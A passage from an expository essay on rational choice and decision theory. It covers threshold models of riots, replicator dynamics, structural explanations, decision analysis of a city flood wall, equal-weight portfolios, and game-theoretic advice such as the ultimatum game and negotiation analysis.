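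Their second objection is that the budget constraint limits a buyer's bid to what the good is worth to her, not to the money she has. A buyer who has 15 in her purse and values the flour at 10 can afford to bid 15, but Gode and Sunder's rule stops her at 10. No exchange could enforce this rule, because it doesn't know what the flour is worth to her. The rule describes traders who refuse to make a loss, so the efficiency comes partly from their behaviour. In *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, Tubaro likewise argues that the programs are more rational than people had thought, since they act in ways that improve their utility even though they don't maximise it.

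This is a fair correction, but to refuse a bad deal, a trader needs to know only what the flour is worth to her. She doesn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour, so a market can still achieve most of the possible gains without strategic reasoning. Cleverer traders may even do worse. *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports that markets of smart traders became more efficient when the rules restricted what the traders could do. Sunder (2023) accepts in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes depend on the traders' intelligence and others do not. In the random markets, intelligence has little effect on who ends up with the flour but a large effect on how stable the price is.

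### A riot that stops at one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

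If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but everyone else would need to see at least two rioters, so the riot would stop at one person. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, and no survey of attitudes would distinguish the two crowds. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as peaceful citizens watching a troublemaker.

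The same calculation works for any crowd. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

In Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins a riot once enough others have joined. If F(r) is the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below r, the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, F(1%) is 2%, so the riot grows past the first person and eventually includes everyone. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, F(1%) is 1% and the riot stops at one person. Granovetter found equally abrupt changes with more realistic thresholds. When thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, about six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly all 100 riot if it is just over.

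Chance can have the same effect. Suppose every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 percent of these crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, so no one starts a riot. Another 14 percent will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so that person riots alone. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, and two cities with identical populations can have very different histories of rioting.

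The result depends on the model's assumption that people react to what they see and don't look ahead. Suppose one of the two people with threshold 2 in the second crowd knows everybody else's threshold. He can work out that if he joins, the other person with threshold 2 will follow, then the person with threshold 3, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If he is willing to riot alongside two or more others, he has good reason to start, and the riot that the single change prevented would happen after all.

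A little randomness in people's decisions might also help a riot spread. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, assumed that people sometimes join before their threshold is reached, and sometimes fail to join or drop out after it is reached. In their main simulations, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter joins with a probability of 45 percent instead of zero. They simulated crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the riots spread to nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the added randomness, all of them spread to nearly everyone within about 25 steps, so the crowd's behaviour became more predictable even though individual decisions were partly random.

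This changes the advice to a protest organiser. If thresholds are exact, the organiser must make sure that the few people willing to go first turn up. Macy and Evtushenko think this still holds for small groups. In a large group, where somebody is likely to act early by chance, they recommend building general enthusiasm and being patient.

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from Thomas Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods, in which people decide whether to move away. Suppose a street has five green and five blue households. One green household will stay only while at least half the street is green, two need 40 percent and one needs 30 percent. The fifth moves away for a job, and a blue household replaces it. The street is now 40 percent green, so the household that needs half leaves. If blue households keep moving in, the green share falls to 30 percent and the two that need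 40 percent leave. That reduces the share to 10 percent, and the last green household leaves too. The street becomes entirely blue, although every green household was content with an even mix. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling also applied such models to applause, jaywalking and bank runs.

### Selection in place of reasoning

The people in these models still respond to each other. In 1978 Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker described a population whose members needn't respond to anything, because each simply keeps its strategy and the strategies spread at different rates. Biologists and economists call their formula the replicator equation:

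dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population with strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if its payoff is below average. If the population changes in separate rounds, a common version multiplies each strategy's share by fᵢ/f̄ every round.

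In the bakeries' Prisoner's Dilemma, two bakeries with high prices earn 3 each, two that cut prices earn 1 each, and a bakery that cuts alone earns 5 while the other earns 0. Suppose a city has many bakeries, each of which keeps its founder's pricing policy. They compete in random pairs, and each policy gains branches in proportion to its earnings. If 90 percent keep prices high, those bakeries earn 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, while the price-cutters earn 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The average over all bakeries is 2.89, so the share with high prices falls to 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or 84 percent.

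| Rounds completed | Share with high prices | Earnings with high prices | Earnings with cut prices | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| **1** | 84% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| **2** | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| **3** | 63% | 1.90 | 3.53 | 2.50 |
| **5** | 31% | 0.94 | 2.25 | 1.84 |
| **7** | 5% | 0.16 | 1.21 | 1.16 |

The population approaches the Nash equilibrium in which everyone cuts prices, although no baker has compared the two policies. Average earnings fall in every round because selection favours any policy that does better than its rivals, even one that makes everybody poorer.

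The replicator equation gives the terms of game theory new meanings. A strategy is a trait rather than a plan, and a payoff measures how fast the trait spreads rather than how much anyone wants the outcome. An equilibrium is a state in which the population stops changing. If the equation governs a population playing Ana and Ben's game, waiting spreads when more than 60 percent wait and dies out when fewer do. The arithmetic is the same as for Ana's choice, but the threshold is now a share of the population rather than a level of belief.

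A population's mix of strategies may never settle. In a game like rock, paper, scissors, each strategy can spread until the one that beats it becomes more successful, so their shares of the population rise and fall in a cycle. Three types of male Californian side-blotched lizard compete for mates in roughly this way.

Selection can also lead to a different result from reasoning. Suppose new bakeries open close to their parent branch, so that 60 percent of bakeries compete with one of their own kind and the rest compete in random pairs. If half of all bakeries keep prices high, those bakeries earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4, while the others earn 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. High prices now spread from any starting share. Yet any single baker would earn more by cutting prices, whatever the competitor did. Knowing who competes with whom is therefore more useful for predicting what happens in this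 city than knowing how well bakers reason.

### When people have little choice

In their 1994 article *Rational Choice and Social Theory*, the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that many of rational choice theory's successes don't depend on psychology. They used the comparison with selection to explain why the theory succeeds in some places and fails in others. Most philosophers read it as a theory about individuals' beliefs and preferences, which makes it look unrealistic, because people often settle for an option that is good enough and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

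*Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) sets out the argument that where competition or scarcity severely limits what people can do, a theorist can work out their interests from their position without asking what they think. The same pattern would appear if other people took their places, so their position explains it better than their psychology does. Firms, for example, must make a profit to survive, whatever their owners care about. For the same reason, political parties competing for votes are easier to predict than individual voters.

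Satz and Ferejohn also cite James Scott's work on peasants who avoid risk because they live close to starvation. Suppose a family needs ten sacks of grain a year and can't store any. One crop always yields 11 sacks, while another yields 20 in good years and 6 in bad ones, which are equally likely. The second crop yields 13 on average, but a family that plants it has only a 1 in 32 chance of avoiding a shortage for five years. Almost all the families still farming after five years will be growing the safe crop. Some may have calculated the risk, while others were timid or copied their parents.

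Satz and Ferejohn don't deny that people have beliefs and desires, and they accept that a structural explanation must be compatible with at least one account of what individuals do. But many accounts may fit, and choosing one can hide that the others would have led to the same result. They also warn against inferring from the success of the theory of the firm that people are natural maximisers. Protevi adds that someone might treat people's failure to maximise as a defect and redesign institutions to force them to maximise.

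The argument fits experimental evidence that people played the equilibrium far more often when mistakes were expensive. But harsh conditions alone cannot explain behaviour when more than one equilibrium is possible, as in a bank run. A depositor's position explains why she would follow the others, but not whether they will withdraw their money.

*Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1* (Ferejohn, 2003) describes a different objection from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a real causal explanation of an intentional action must follow the way people deliberate, using the concepts of their own culture. This is convincing if the question is why one family planted the safe crop, but less so if it is why nearly every surviving family grows it, since the families that chose otherwise are gone. Ferejohn and Satz made a related concession in a reply to the political scientists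 Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, critics of rational choice theory. They defended the search for universal explanations but allowed that a single causal mechanism might govern action only within certain kinds of choice.

### What thresholds and payoffs leave out

These models do not specify why people have the thresholds they do, so anyone who wants to know the thresholds in advance has to study the people. Granovetter calls thresholds "purely behavioral", but he also assumes that people are rational and that a person's threshold is the point at which joining benefits that person on balance. Macy and Evtushenko point out that the model works equally well if thresholds reflect how excitable people are or how easily they give in to social pressure. It can also describe the spread of a disease, where a threshold is the number of infected people someone must meet before falling ill.

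Granovetter admits that inferring thresholds from the order in which people acted explains little. Predicting thresholds is a better test. David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics, then predicted outcomes in the other five. The model predicted far better than standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but it did worse when they explained less. Even the good results need caution, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women decided.

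The payoffs in the replicator equation raise the same problem only in some cases. If bakeries spread or close according to their profits, the payoff is money, whatever the bakers want. But if bakers copy competitors who seem to be doing well, the result depends on whom they notice and what they regard as doing well. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed in 1997 that the equation also describes a simple model of learning in which individuals repeat whatever has been rewarded.

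A government may therefore be unable to tell from a record of falling prices whether bakers are imitating each other, learning from experience or going out of business, but it needs to know if it wants to stop the fall. If price-cutting spreads because other bakeries close, preventing bankruptcies would slow it, but the same policy might do nothing if bakers are copying their successful competitors.

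Threshold models have the same weakness, even when they fit perfectly. Suppose 100 people open their umbrellas one after another as the rain gets heavier. An observer could assign them thresholds from 0 to 99, although none of them is looking at the others. Persuading the first person to keep his umbrella closed would not affect the rest, whereas restraining the first person in Granovetter's first crowd would prevent the riot.

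An intervention can also change people's thresholds. Granovetter notes that when police arrive in force, joining a riot becomes riskier, but some people with strong political views may find it more worthwhile. He also discusses interviews in which the sociologist David Matza found that most members of delinquent groups did not think it right to break the law and did not particularly want to. They joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Their thresholds would look the same as those of boys who enjoyed stealing cars. But telling each boy what the others privately thought might stop a group of reluctant boys, while it would only encourage a group that enjoyed stealing.

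## Advice from expected-utility theory

Expected-utility theory often predicts people's choices badly, but it might still help them choose better. Its advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility. To follow it, a decision maker has to list the options and what might happen, and assign a probability to each possibility and a utility to each outcome. Helping clients do this is called decision analysis.

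### Should the city build a wall?

Suppose a city is deciding whether to protect itself against a severe river flood over the next thirty years. It can do nothing, spend 10 million on pumps that would halve the damage, or spend 30 million on a wall that would prevent it. The flood would cost the city 200 million if unprotected, and the city's engineers put the probability of a flood in that period at 10 percent. The table gives total costs in millions.

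| | No flood (90%) | Flood (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| **Buy pumps** | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| **Build the wall** | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The wall has the highest expected cost. But a loss of 200 million might bankrupt the city, so the mayor may be willing to pay more than the average loss to avoid it. To find out how much more, an analyst gives a utility of 1 to losing nothing and 0 to losing 200 million. He then asks the mayor to compare a certain loss of 30 million with a lottery between those two outcomes, and changes the odds until she finds the two options equally bad. If that happens at a 96 percent chance of losing nothing, losing 30 million has a utility of 0.96.

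Suppose the same procedure gives a utility of 0.99 to losing 10 million and 0.60 to losing 110 million. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of 0.90, the pumps 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951, and the wall 0.96. The city should build the wall because it has the highest expected utility.

An analyst would next check how much the result depends on the engineers' estimate. With these utilities, the pumps are better than the wall if the probability of a flood is below about 7.7 percent, and doing nothing is best if it is below about 1.6 percent. The analyst can also work out what better information would be worth. If the mayor could learn for certain whether a flood was coming, she would build the wall only if it was. Interpolation between her utilities shows that she should pay at most about 22 million for that knowledge. She should pay less for any real study, because none could be so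 reliable.

The calculation uses the mayor's attitude to risk for the whole city, although floodplain residents might see the risk differently. It also assumes that the river will not react to the wall the way an opponent would.

### One outcome, several utilities

The mayor compared a certain loss with a lottery and adjusted the probability, a procedure called probability equivalence. In certainty equivalence, the analyst would instead fix the lottery at a 96 percent chance of losing nothing and ask her which certain loss is equally bad. If she is consistent, she will answer 30 million. Suppose she says 20 million. Losing 20 million then has a utility of 0.96, and interpolating between that and the 0.60 for losing 110 million gives the wall a utility of only 0.92, so the analyst should recommend the pumps.

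People do give inconsistent answers of this kind. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people both kinds of question and found that probability equivalence gave systematically higher utilities. The problem matters most in medicine, where analysts use utilities to compare treatments. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite an earlier study in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the method.

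One response is to correct the answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed using prospect theory to work out what people's answers reveal about their utilities, then using expected utility to recommend a choice. Suppose a patient with chronic pain finds her condition exactly as good as a treatment with an 80 percent chance of full health and a 20 percent chance of death. On expected-utility theory, her condition has a utility of 0.80. But if she sees death as a loss from her present state, prospect theory implies that she gives it extra weight. With typical values from experiments, an 80 percent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.61, a 20 percent chance of a loss has a weight of 0.26, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The utility u of her condition then satisfies

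0.61 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.26 × u

which gives a utility of about 0.51.

This correction could change the patient's treatment, so the analyst needs to be confident it is right. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that the weights vary widely between individuals, so typical values may be wrong for her. The correction also treats her extra fear of loss as a bias. If she would still endorse that fear after thinking about it, the corrected utility no longer represents what she wants.

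Another response is to avoid offering a certain outcome. In one method that Bleichrodt and colleagues tested, both options carry a risk of death. For example, the patient chooses between a 35 percent chance of living with her condition and some chance of full health. If she finds a 21 percent chance of full health equally good, her condition has a utility of 0.21/0.35 = 0.60. Under expected-utility theory, the two methods of this kind were consistent with each other, but the three that compared a certain outcome with a gamble were not. None of the theories the researchers tested, including prospect theory, fully explained the answers to all five methods.

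The analyst can also show the mayor that her answers conflict and ask her to think again. The mayor doesn't need to give an exact utility. Since the pumps score 0.951, she only has to decide whether she would rather lose 30 million for certain or take roughly a one in twenty chance of losing 200 million.

### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage, whose axioms extend the theory to cases without known probabilities, recommended this kind of second thought, and he revised his own answers to the Allais choices when someone pointed out that they were inconsistent. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) argues that this habit explains why Savage limited his theory to what he called small worlds. In a small world, people can list every relevant state and consider in advance how they would respond to anything they might learn. They can then adjust their judgements until these are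 consistent. Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory where this is impossible.

According to *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds*, designing a can that uses as little tin as possible is a small-world problem, because the manufacturer can establish that no other design uses less. Aircraft flight controls present a large-world design problem, because nobody can list all the conditions in which the aircraft will have to fly.

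Binmore compares applying Savage's axioms everywhere to applying Euclid's geometry to the surface of the Earth. Euclid's geometry assumes a flat surface. That assumption is harmless for a triangle drawn in a field, whose angles add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, but not for one that covers a continent, whose angles add up to noticeably more.

Savage's theory assumes that learning something new never gives people a reason to reconsider how they compared the possibilities that remain. This is reasonable if they have already thought through everything they might learn. But suppose the city discovers after building the wall that heavy rain collects behind it and can't drain into the river. This possibility wasn't in the table, so the mayor has no earlier judgement about it to update and has to think again about what the wall is worth.

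Even in a small world, Savage's axioms guarantee only consistency. A gambler who feels lucky can bet consistently on roulette while having the wrong probabilities. Binmore points out that physicists keep using both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own domain. They are right to care about accuracy as well as consistency, but the axioms include no rule for trading one off against the other.

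Every model omits something, so the theory would arguably be useless if it worked only in perfectly small worlds. Binmore has no objection to starting from probabilities that have worked well in similar cases, as insurers do with house fires. But adding a state called "something else" to the table doesn't make a large world small. Suppose the mayor gives that state a probability of 5 percent. The wall is better than the pumps by only 0.009 on her utility scale, so the recommendation would reverse if the wall were worse by more than about 0.17 in that state. To check whether it is, she would have to estimate the utility of consequences she can't describe.

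### Equal shares

Investment is an unusually good test of advice from a formal model, because researchers can use decades of data to calculate what an investor who followed the advice would have earned. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to choose a portfolio by balancing its average return against its variance, a measure of how much the return fluctuates. Under some standard assumptions, this maximises expected utility. The simplest alternative is to divide the money equally among the available assets.

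In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 optimising models with dividing money equally among the available assets, using seven sets of market data. They used past returns to calculate each model's portfolio, then measured how it performed in later months. Their measures included the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns) and the certain return that would give the investor the same expected utility as the portfolio. No model was consistently better than equal division on either measure, and none consistently required less trading.

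The researchers blame errors in the inputs. A formula that is optimal when the inputs are correct can produce a ruinous bet when one of them is slightly wrong. *1/N* (2006), an earlier draft, gives the example of two shares with the same average return of 8 percent, the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio divides the money equally. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first return at 9 percent, the formula makes the holdings proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100 percent, these become 635 percent in the first share and −535 percent in the second, which means borrowing and selling shares worth more than five times the investor's wealth.

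More data would reduce the errors, but the amount required is enormous. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive an approximate condition for the basic optimised portfolio to have the higher Sharpe ratio:

N/T < (1 − δ²)/(1 + δ²/S²)

Here N is the number of assets, T is the number of months of data, S is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and δ is the fraction of S that equal division achieves. If δ is 0.85 and S is about 0.144, which is close to the figure for the American stock market, N/T must be below 0.78 percent. An investor with 25 assets would therefore need about 3,200 months of data, or more than 260 years, and markets that long ago would be a poor guide to today's. DeMiguel and colleagues had found that a similar amount of data was needed, and reported that investors normally use five or ten years.

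Defenders of optimisation have questioned the test. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that optimisation does badly because expected returns are estimated from short recent samples, which often gives implausible results. They found that optimised portfolios usually did better than equal division when the inputs were simple and avoided this problem. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) reports a related criticism, that the design of the 2009 study put optimisation at an inherent disadvantage. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising.

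These replies largely agree with DeMiguel and colleagues about the source of the problem, but differ on whether investors can obtain good enough inputs. Investors who overestimate their own forecasting ability would still be safer with equal division.

Optimisation has not reliably beaten equal division on more recent data either. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. More strategies beat equal division on particular datasets than in the original study, but none did so on all of them. The basic optimised portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one set of American shares, compared with 0.19 for equal division. On a set of industry portfolios, it had 0.06 and equal division had 0.22, so an investor would have needed to know in advance which method would do better on the assets in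 question.

Equal division isn't complete advice either, because somebody still has to decide which options to include. A saver who follows it will put five sixths of his money in shares if he is offered five share funds and one bond fund, but only one sixth if he is offered one share fund and five bond funds.

### When the numbers are missing

In the LSE interview *Decision theory with a human face* (2016), the philosopher Richard Bradley explains that his book on uncertainty uses standard Bayesian decision theory as a point of contrast. Real decision makers may lack precise degrees of belief, settled preferences or a complete list of what could happen.

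A comment on the online essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* gives the example of designing a vase. The designer wants it to be strong, light, cheap and beautiful, but doesn't know how much strength to give up for lightness until she has held several vases, so a utility function written down beforehand would be a guess.

Some advice doesn't require exact numbers. Suppose the mayor can say only that the probability of a flood lies between 5 and 15 percent and that the utility of losing 30 million lies between 0.92 and 0.96. Throughout these ranges, the pumps are better than doing nothing, so she can rule that option out. But the ranges are too wide to determine whether the pumps are better than the wall.

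A more cautious rule would settle the choice by comparing the options at the least favourable probability for each. If she fixes the utility of losing 30 million at 0.96, the wall scores 0.96 and the pumps 0.9315, so she should build the wall. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with the weights reflecting caution. The wall is then the better choice if the worst case gets more than about 27 percent of the weight. In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), Binmore likewise extends the theory to large worlds by assigning a number to each event. But the decision maker still has to supply something that the evidence doesn't determine, such as how cautious to be.

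The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise probabilities lead to bad choices. Suppose one bet loses 10 if a flood comes and wins 15 if it doesn't, and a second wins 15 if the flood comes and loses 10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain 5. But someone who thinks the probability of a flood could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, and judges each bet by its lowest expected value in that range, will refuse both. A defender of imprecise probabilities can reply that she should evaluate the bets together if she knows that both are coming. She would then accept the pair, but she may have to stick to that plan even though she would refuse each bet on its own.

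Unawareness is harder to deal with, because the decision maker can't assign even an imprecise probability to something she hasn't thought of. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when people discover a new possibility, they should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the mayor learns about the rainwater and gives flooding from rain alone a probability of 20 percent. The probability of a river flood then falls from 10 to 8 percent and that of no flood from 90 to 72 percent, so the ratio is still one to nine. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can also change this ratio. If the mayor discovers an old dam upstream, for example, she should think a river flood more likely than before. She can't learn from either view how to prepare for discoveries she hasn't made, but the possibility of surprises is a reason to favour plans that she can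 change later. She could buy the pumps now and build the wall in ten years, whereas building the wall first and switching to pumps later would waste money.

### What the rivals need

Decision analysis has long been used despite these problems. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high to build the dikes by comparing the cost of raising them with the expected damage from floods. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that most applied decision analyses have been in health. This record is stronger evidence that organisations find the method useful than that their decisions turned out better, because nobody can observe how the same organisation would have done without it.

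Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a plan in thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and improve it. For the city, they might vary the rainfall, the height of the river and the number of people living behind the wall. If the wall did badly mainly in futures with heavy rain, they could propose a smaller wall with drainage pumps. This doesn't require agreement on probabilities at the start, and it may reveal problems that don't show up in a two-column table. But the analysts still have to choose which futures to simulate and what counts as failure.

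They also need a way to compare plans that fail in different futures. One method is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for what actually happened. The largest regret is 170 million for doing nothing, 80 million for the pumps and 30 million for the wall, so this method selects the wall. It would select the wall even if the chance of a flood were one in a million, when the expected damage to an unprotected city would be only 200. Few people would spend 30 million to avoid that, and expected utility explains why they shouldn't.

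Advisers also need to know when to trust simple rules, such as dividing money equally among assets. DeMiguel and colleagues judged equal division partly by the investor's expected utility, and formal theory helps explain its success. Yuan and Zhou prove that it becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives returns and the other risks average out. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes a 2012 proof for investors who distrust their probability estimates. If such an investor chooses the portfolio that does best under the worst probabilities within some distance of the estimates, that portfolio approaches equal division as the distance grows.

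Expected utility can therefore help check a plan even when it can't select one. If the city's engineers can't agree on the probability of a flood, an analyst can ask them whether it is above or below 7.7 percent, the point at which the mayor should switch from the pumps to the wall.

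## Advice from game theory

Competitors and negotiators respond to each other's choices, whereas a river doesn't respond to the wall a city builds against it. Game theory's usual advice to people who face such responses is to play their part in a Nash equilibrium. That strategy is the best reply only if the other players also play their parts, so an adviser who recommends it needs some reason to think they will.

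### Dividing ten units

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 and the proposer must offer a whole number from 1 to 10. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9.

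An even split can also be a Nash equilibrium. If the responder plans to refuse anything below 5, the proposer does best to offer 5, and the responder loses nothing by his plan because he never has to refuse. Game theorists usually dismiss this equilibrium because the responder would have no reason to refuse if the proposer did offer 1. The standard advice therefore assumes that the responder wants only money and considers only the offer in front of him.

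Now suppose the proposer knows how often people accept each offer. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if he accepts | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20% | 9 | 1.8 |
| **2** | 40% | 8 | 3.2 |
| **3** | 70% | 7 | 4.9 |
| **4** | 95% | 6 | 5.7 |
| **5** | 100% | 5 | 5.0 |

She should offer 4, which earns her more than three times as much as the equilibrium offer.

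According to *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (2024), the most common offer is about half the total, and real responders refuse offers of a fifth or less about half the time. At that rate, a proposer who offers 2 out of 10 earns about 4 on average, less than they would from an even split, which nearly everybody accepts.

Most of these experiments used university students. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies and found much more variation. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) reports that Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused 24 percent of all offers in that study and 43 percent of offers of a fifth or less, while the Tsimané of Bolivia refused none, even when offers were low. A proposer who offered 2 would therefore have earned about 4.6 on average among the Hadza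 and 8 among the Tsimané. The standard advice would have worked well among the Tsimané but badly among the Hadza.

The researchers' later report, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005), found that people's play often resembled their everyday life, and that individual economic and demographic characteristics did not reliably explain it. The Aché of Paraguay, for example, divide meat equally among all households, whoever caught it, and their most common offer was half. An adviser may therefore learn more from how a community usually shares than from a particular responder's age or wealth.

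*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) studies why people refuse offers. Responders in its model may feel spite, and may also consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. Only responders with some spite refuse a positive offer, although the moral reasoning can make a spiteful person more demanding. If a responder loses a third of a unit of satisfaction for every unit the proposer keeps, he refuses an offer of 2 out of 10, because 2 − 8/3 is negative, but accepts an offer of 3, because 3 − 7/3 is positive.

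If a game theorist includes this spite in the payoffs, offering 3 to this responder becomes the equilibrium choice. If responders differ and the proposer knows how common each type is, the equilibrium offer is the one with the highest average payoff for the proposer, as in the table. The equilibrium offer is then good advice, but only because someone has first found out what responders are like.

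### Forecasting an opponent

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, proposed that players should treat an opponent's choice like any other uncertain event. An adviser should forecast what the opponent will do, then recommend the option with the highest expected utility. On this view, the number of players matters little, as does whether one player's gain is another's loss, because the calculation is the same. Repetition matters more, since earlier rounds can improve the forecast.

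Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In the bank example where the government guaranteed 80 to Ben alone, Ana could work out, without any record of Ben's past behaviour, that he would wait. Harsanyi added that even when players are not fully rational, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

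Kadane and Larkey can accept much of this, because Ana is free to use Ben's rationality as evidence in her forecast. But that evidence doesn't always determine what Ben will do. In the original bank run, a rational Ben might wait or withdraw, so Ana needs some other basis for her probability. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called the two approaches "virtually first cousins", but said managers should pay attention to the differences.

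Harsanyi's position is strongest in games of pure conflict. With the scoring rates from European football, a kicker who shoots to his natural side 61.5 percent of the time will score 79.6 percent of his penalties whatever the goalkeeper does. If his coach finds that a certain keeper dives to that side 70 percent of the time, shooting to the other side would succeed 84 percent of the time. But if the keeper expects this and dives there too, the kicker scores only 58.3 percent of the time. Compared with the 61.5 percent mix, acting on the forecast may raise his scoring rate by about 4 percentage points or lower it by 21. A comment on the blog post *What use is game theory?* (2011) recommends the same caution in poker, where equilibrium play limits losses against a stronger opponent.

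Ana has no such protection. If she plays her part in the equilibrium where both wait, and Ben withdraws, she gets 40.

The keeper may be forecasting too. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains how adversarial risk analysis tries to deal with this by modelling the opponent's goals, beliefs and reasoning. The coach might assign a probability of 0.5 to the keeper following his habit, 0.3 to the keeper diving the other way because he expects the kicker to exploit that habit, and 0.2 to the keeper playing the equilibrium. Together, these give a probability of about 0.47 that the keeper dives to the natural side. Shooting to that side now scores 82 percent of the time and shooting to the other side 75 percent, so the coach's advice switches to the natural side.

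This method makes the coach's assumptions explicit, but he can't use it to check whether 0.3 is right. It also becomes unwieldy when the opponent has many options. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) points out that the model of an opponent's decisions can grow exponentially, and that most published examples are small.

### Advising one side

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa developed a similar approach for negotiators. In *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*, Tsay and Bazerman (2009) describe how his 1982 book *The Art and Science of Negotiation* moved away from games between "impeccably rational, supersmart people". Raiffa gave prescriptive advice to one party and used descriptive research to predict how the others would really behave.

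That research can change the advice. Suppose a buyer and a seller disagree about what a bakery is worth. If both were fully rational, sharing a neutral report on the business might bring them closer. But Tsay and Bazerman cite experiments in which additional neutral information made people's views of a fair outcome more extreme, because they interpreted it in their own favour. In another study, people preferred $7 for each side to $8 for themselves and $10 for the other side. People may therefore refuse an offer of more money if it also leaves them further behind the other side.

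Raiffa's clients make such mistakes too. In one negotiation class, 68 percent of business students predicted that their results would be in the top quarter. An adviser may have to correct a client's forecast before using it.

*Negotiation Analysis*, a 1992 review of this approach, adds that negotiators can try to change the game itself, for instance by improving what they will get if the talks fail. A buyer who finds a second bakery for sale has less to lose if the first seller refuses, whatever that seller is thinking.

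The approach works less well when both sides have advisers. Findings about how untrained people negotiate may not apply to a seller who has read the same book, and Harsanyi's assumption that she is rational may then be the better guide.

### Fables

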